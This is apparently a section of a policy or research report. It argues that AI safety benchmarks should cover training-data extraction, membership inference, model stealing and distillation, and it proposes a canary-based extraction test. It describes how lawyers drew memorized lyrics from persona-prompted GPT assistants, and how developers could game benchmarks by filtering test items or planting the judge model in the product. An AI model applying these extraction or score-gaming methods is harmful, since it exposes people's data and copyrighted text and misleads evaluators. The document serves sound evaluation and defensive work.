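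But jailbreak benchmarks have the same problem, and suites include them anyway. Rando and colleagues make their complaint about jailbreak research and then extend it to prompt injection. Jailbreak benchmarks are also harder to score than verbatim extraction tests, because "harmful" has no formal definition and testers usually rely on a judge model to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge can be wrong, and an attack can fool it. A developer could even put the same judge inside its product, block everything it flags, and get a perfect score. An extraction test can instead compare the output with the original text, word by word. Developers can cheat here too, by blocking the texts they expect in the test, so testers need to keep some of the texts secret.

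The premise that a benchmark needs repeatable scores is also too strict, because a result can still be useful after the product has changed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany on April 30, 2025, more than six months before the Munich judgment, and the court still ruled on what that model had done. Similarly, a buyer can learn something about a developer's practices from tests of its last three models, if the testers record the version, the date and the number of attempts.

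Testers who need exact repetition can use open-weight models, as MLCommons did for its jailbreak benchmark. They can also ask the developer to keep the underlying model available, so that extraction and membership scores stay comparable even if the service adds filters. Parameter recovery is easy to retest because the result depends on a few features of the interface. The provider can change those features, but the tester can check them quickly.

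The argument is most convincing for distillation from a live service. How much a distiller can collect depends partly on how quickly the provider bans accounts, so a score from one week may not hold the next. A test with an open-weight teacher is repeatable, but it measures how well a student model learns from the answers and leaves out the provider's enforcement.

Rando and colleagues are wary of treating secrecy and constant change as protection. They acknowledge that layered defenses have clearly protected users from harmful content. But they warn that opaque systems prevent thorough testing, and that a lack of such testing has led to severe breaches in other areas of security.

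### How much harm the attacks do

Much of the text that researchers have extracted was already public, and membership tests on large models are barely more accurate than guessing. If these attacks do little harm because they reveal so little, benchmark developers can reasonably focus on other risks.

The first point is true of the published attacks, but it is a poor guide to harm. A person whose contact details GPT-2 revealed is no better off because most of the other extracted text was harmless. European regulators take a similar view in Opinion 28/2024, where they consider how likely it is that someone could obtain individuals' data.

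Reproducing public text can also have serious legal consequences, as GEMA v. OpenAI shows. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued over nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom assistants built on GPT-4o for the lyrics, the chorus or a particular verse. The custom assistants had been told they were experts who could reproduce every song text correctly. The lawyers had switched off web search, so the models could not have fetched the words from a web page during the conversation. The models returned altered but recognizable versions of the lyrics.

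The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held on November 11, 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of the song lyrics in dispute. The lyrics were fixed in the weights and a user could make them appear, so the court did not require that they exist as a separate file inside the model. It held that the German exception for text and data mining covered copies made while preparing the training data, but not the memorized copies. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and their output, to disclose its revenue from doing so, and to pay damages. A later proceeding will determine the amount, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

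The court held OpenAI responsible for the output because the prompts were simple, but it accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer. A benchmark should therefore report separately what a model reproduces on a plain request and what it reproduces only after a jailbreak.

The judgment is not final. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was appealing. The company says the court misunderstood the technology, and that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. In June 2026, Hogan Lovells still listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the EU's Court of Justice may also settle some of the legal questions in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

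The Munich court has meanwhile ruled against another company, Suno, whose model generates music. It found for GEMA on July 31 in LG München I (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared memorization in the weights to MP3 compression, and that their conclusion contradicts a British ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI. Courts therefore disagree about whether a model can contain a copy.

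Two American judgments from June 2025 do not establish that extraction does little harm, though they may seem to support that view. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges found that training can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues report that, according to both judgments, the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. That finding concerns the evidence in the two cases, not how much the companies' models had memorized. Researchers have extracted a nearly complete *Harry Potter* novel from an Anthropic model and from a Meta model. Its author was not a plaintiff in either case, so the extractions do not show what would have happened with the plaintiffs' books, but they do show why a court, like a benchmark user, should not assume that an untested risk is small.

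For membership inference, the harm argument is reasonable when a large model has seen a document once, but Li and colleagues' results on court cases suggest that it fails for a model that a hospital fine-tunes on patient records over several passes.

The argument is most persuasive for parameter recovery, since the single layer that researchers have recovered has no immediate practical use. A benchmark developer with limited time could reasonably give parameter recovery low priority until someone finds a way to recover more. Distillation can do serious commercial harm, but whether a safety benchmark should cover that harm depends on the benchmark's scope.

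### Safety, security and scope

One argument for leaving these attacks out is that a safety benchmark should measure harm to users and the public, while extraction, membership inference and model stealing mainly concern privacy, copyright and trade secrets. On this view, other people should test for them.

According to Qi and colleagues, this division arose because safety research has traditionally dealt with harm that a system causes to its surroundings, often by accident, while security research protects the system from attackers. They place extraction and membership inference on the security side because both threaten the confidentiality of training data. Research funding has followed the same division. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while the Defense Advanced Research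 Projects Agency funded defenses against such adversaries in a separate program.

The two fields also tend to measure risk differently. If *x* is a request and *harm(x)* is the harm done by the model's answer, they try to make different quantities small:

*safety: the average of harm(x) over ordinary requests*

*security: the maximum of harm(x) over requests an attacker could send*

Suppose a model recites one patient's record in response to an unusual prompt that ordinary users send once in ten million requests. The average harm is close to zero, so a benchmark that reports the average can give this model an excellent score. But an attacker who knows the prompt gets the record on the first try, so the maximum harm is as high as if the model recited the record to everyone.

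This argument is weak because it assumes that someone else will run the tests. Qi and colleagues describe how ambiguous terms can leave a gap in the rules. Academics may call for "AI safety" rules, assuming the term includes security, while policymakers who distinguish the two write rules that cover only safety. The same could happen with benchmarks. A safety team may leave extraction to the security team, which may instead run a jailbreak benchmark because its title contains "security".

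Existing suites do not keep to this boundary either. AILuminate counts privacy and intellectual property among its 12 hazards, so its developers cannot consistently call extraction out of scope, although they can say they measure only the content of replies. The scope argument does justify leaving extraction out of a narrow benchmark, such as a test of help with chemical weapons, if the benchmark has a clear name and lists what it omits.

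Distillation could also be a safety issue in the narrow sense. Providers argue that a copy can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards, and OpenAI used cybersecurity tests in its study of hidden reasoning for this reason. The claim is plausible, because a student trained only on its teacher's programming answers gets few examples of refusals. There is also evidence that training can weaken safeguards the student already has. Rando and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and others that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user does not intend it.

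But providers have a commercial interest in presenting distillation as a danger to the public, so their claim needs testing. A benchmark could measure how often the student model refuses harmful requests, and how well it can carry them out, before and after distillation. Distillation belongs in a safety evaluation if the student becomes more capable of carrying out harmful requests and refuses them less often. If neither happens, the complaint is mainly commercial.

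Whether the scope argument holds for membership inference depends on whose safety is at stake. Revealing that someone was in a study of a rare disease harms that person, though few safety benchmarks were designed with such harm in mind. Recovering a model's final matrix is hard to describe as anything but a security matter, so the scope argument justifies leaving that attack out of safety suites but not out of security suites.

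### Evidence against oneself

A developer that measures how much its model has memorized may produce evidence that a plaintiff can use. If developers also influence which tests enter the common suites, they have a motive to keep extraction out. This motive is a conjecture based on who would benefit.

The court cases give developers a reason to leave these attacks out. If the Munich ruling survives the appeal, a measured extraction rate for lyrics would be evidence that the model contains copies of them. In the American cases, the lack of such evidence helped the developers. A company that tells a court its models do not store retrievable copies might also prefer not to publish results showing which books those models can reproduce.

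Developers' behavior fits the conjecture only partly. Meta published extraction rates for Llama 3 in 2024, during the Kadrey lawsuit, which began in 2023. Google has published rates for Gemini. Both companies reported averages, which can be low even when a model has memorized entire books, so publication may have carried little legal risk. Still, a developer determined to avoid creating evidence would not have published these rates.

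The premise that developers control the suites is weaker still. University researchers, who have different incentives, built HELM's copyright scenario and many of the other tests. The conjecture could explain what companies leave out of their own reports, or perhaps out of a consortium's benchmark, but not gaps across the whole field. Leaving out these attacks also doesn't protect a developer very well, since GEMA's lawyers needed only a chat window to gather their evidence. European data-protection law even gives developers a reason to test for these attacks, because a developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence from tests.

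Incentives also differ between the attacks. Publishing a membership inference result could help authors establish what a company trained on. Publishing a model's width would give competitors a technical detail, which may be why OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold two widths. With distillation, the developer is the victim and benefits from publicity, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described campaigns against them at length. This pattern fits the conjecture, but companies would probably also publicize attacks on themselves for simpler reasons, such as warning other providers.

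An outside evaluator would weaken any incentive to leave these attacks out, because the developer could no longer decide alone whether to run the tests or which results to release.

### A feasible extraction test

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on narrow, well-defined problems, where they can measure progress properly. Extracting planted strings is one such problem. A developer and a trusted evaluator, such as a government institute or an independent auditor, could test it as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

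Before training starts, the evaluator writes 4,000 short records about invented people, each with a name, a town and a random 12-digit membership number, and randomly divides them into four groups of 1,000. The evaluator withholds the first group and plants the others in the training data, with 1 copy of each record in the second group, 8 in the third and 64 in the fourth. Each copy appears in different surrounding text so that software for removing duplicate pages will not delete the repeats. At 60 tokens each, the resulting 73,000 documents would take up less than a millionth of a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

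When the model is ready, the evaluator gives it each name and town and asks for the number. The evaluator fixes the wording in advance, turns web search off, and tries each record exactly 20 times in separate conversations. The test takes 80,000 queries, which cost $160 if each uses 200 tokens and the provider charges $10 per million tokens. A record counts as extracted if the correct number appears in any of the 20 replies.

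This design solves the ground-truth problem, because the evaluator knows which records the model trained on. The evaluator uses the withheld group to measure the false-positive rate. A random guess has one chance in 10¹² of being right, so even one correct answer among the 20,000 replies about withheld people would mean something had gone wrong, such as a leak of the evaluator's list.

The evaluator should publish each extraction rate with a confidence interval. If the model reveals *x* of *N* records, the rate is *p̂ = x / N*, and the standard Wilson interval is

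*( p̂ + z²/2N ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )*

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Suppose the model reveals 37 of the 1,000 records that had 64 copies. The rate is 3.7 percent, and the interval runs from 2.7 to 5.1 percent. If it reveals none of the records with a single copy, the evaluator cannot conclude that the rate is zero. The 95 percent upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3 percent.

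The interval also shows how small a change the test can detect. If the developer's next model reveals 20 of 1,000 comparable records, the rate has fallen by 1.7 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.2 points. The evaluator would need more records to detect a smaller improvement. The interval does not cover differences between training runs. The same model trained again with the data in another order might memorize different records.

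The result applies only to the number of attempts tested, so the evaluator should report it as the extraction rate within 20 queries. A provider that allows customers many more queries per day should expect a higher rate from a patient attacker.

The service may refuse to output anything that looks like personal information, so the evaluator should count refusals separately and repeat the test on the underlying model with the safeguards off. The difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards block. The evaluator can calculate the probability of each number directly on the underlying model. The same records can also serve as canaries for a membership test.

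A dishonest developer could leave the records out of the training data or write a filter that blocks the planted numbers. The evaluator therefore needs permission to search the stored training data and to run the model without output filters. The records should stay secret until the developer retires the model, and the next model should get new ones. The public report would give the method, the model version, the dates and the counts, which is enough for readers to judge the result without helping anyone prepare for the next test.

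Extraction rates for invented membership numbers do not apply to novels or news articles, which have more predictable wording and may have many more copies online. A full extraction test would also include a secret selection of published works, with recent books as controls. Only this part works for models already on sale, because nobody can add a string to a model's training data after training has ended.
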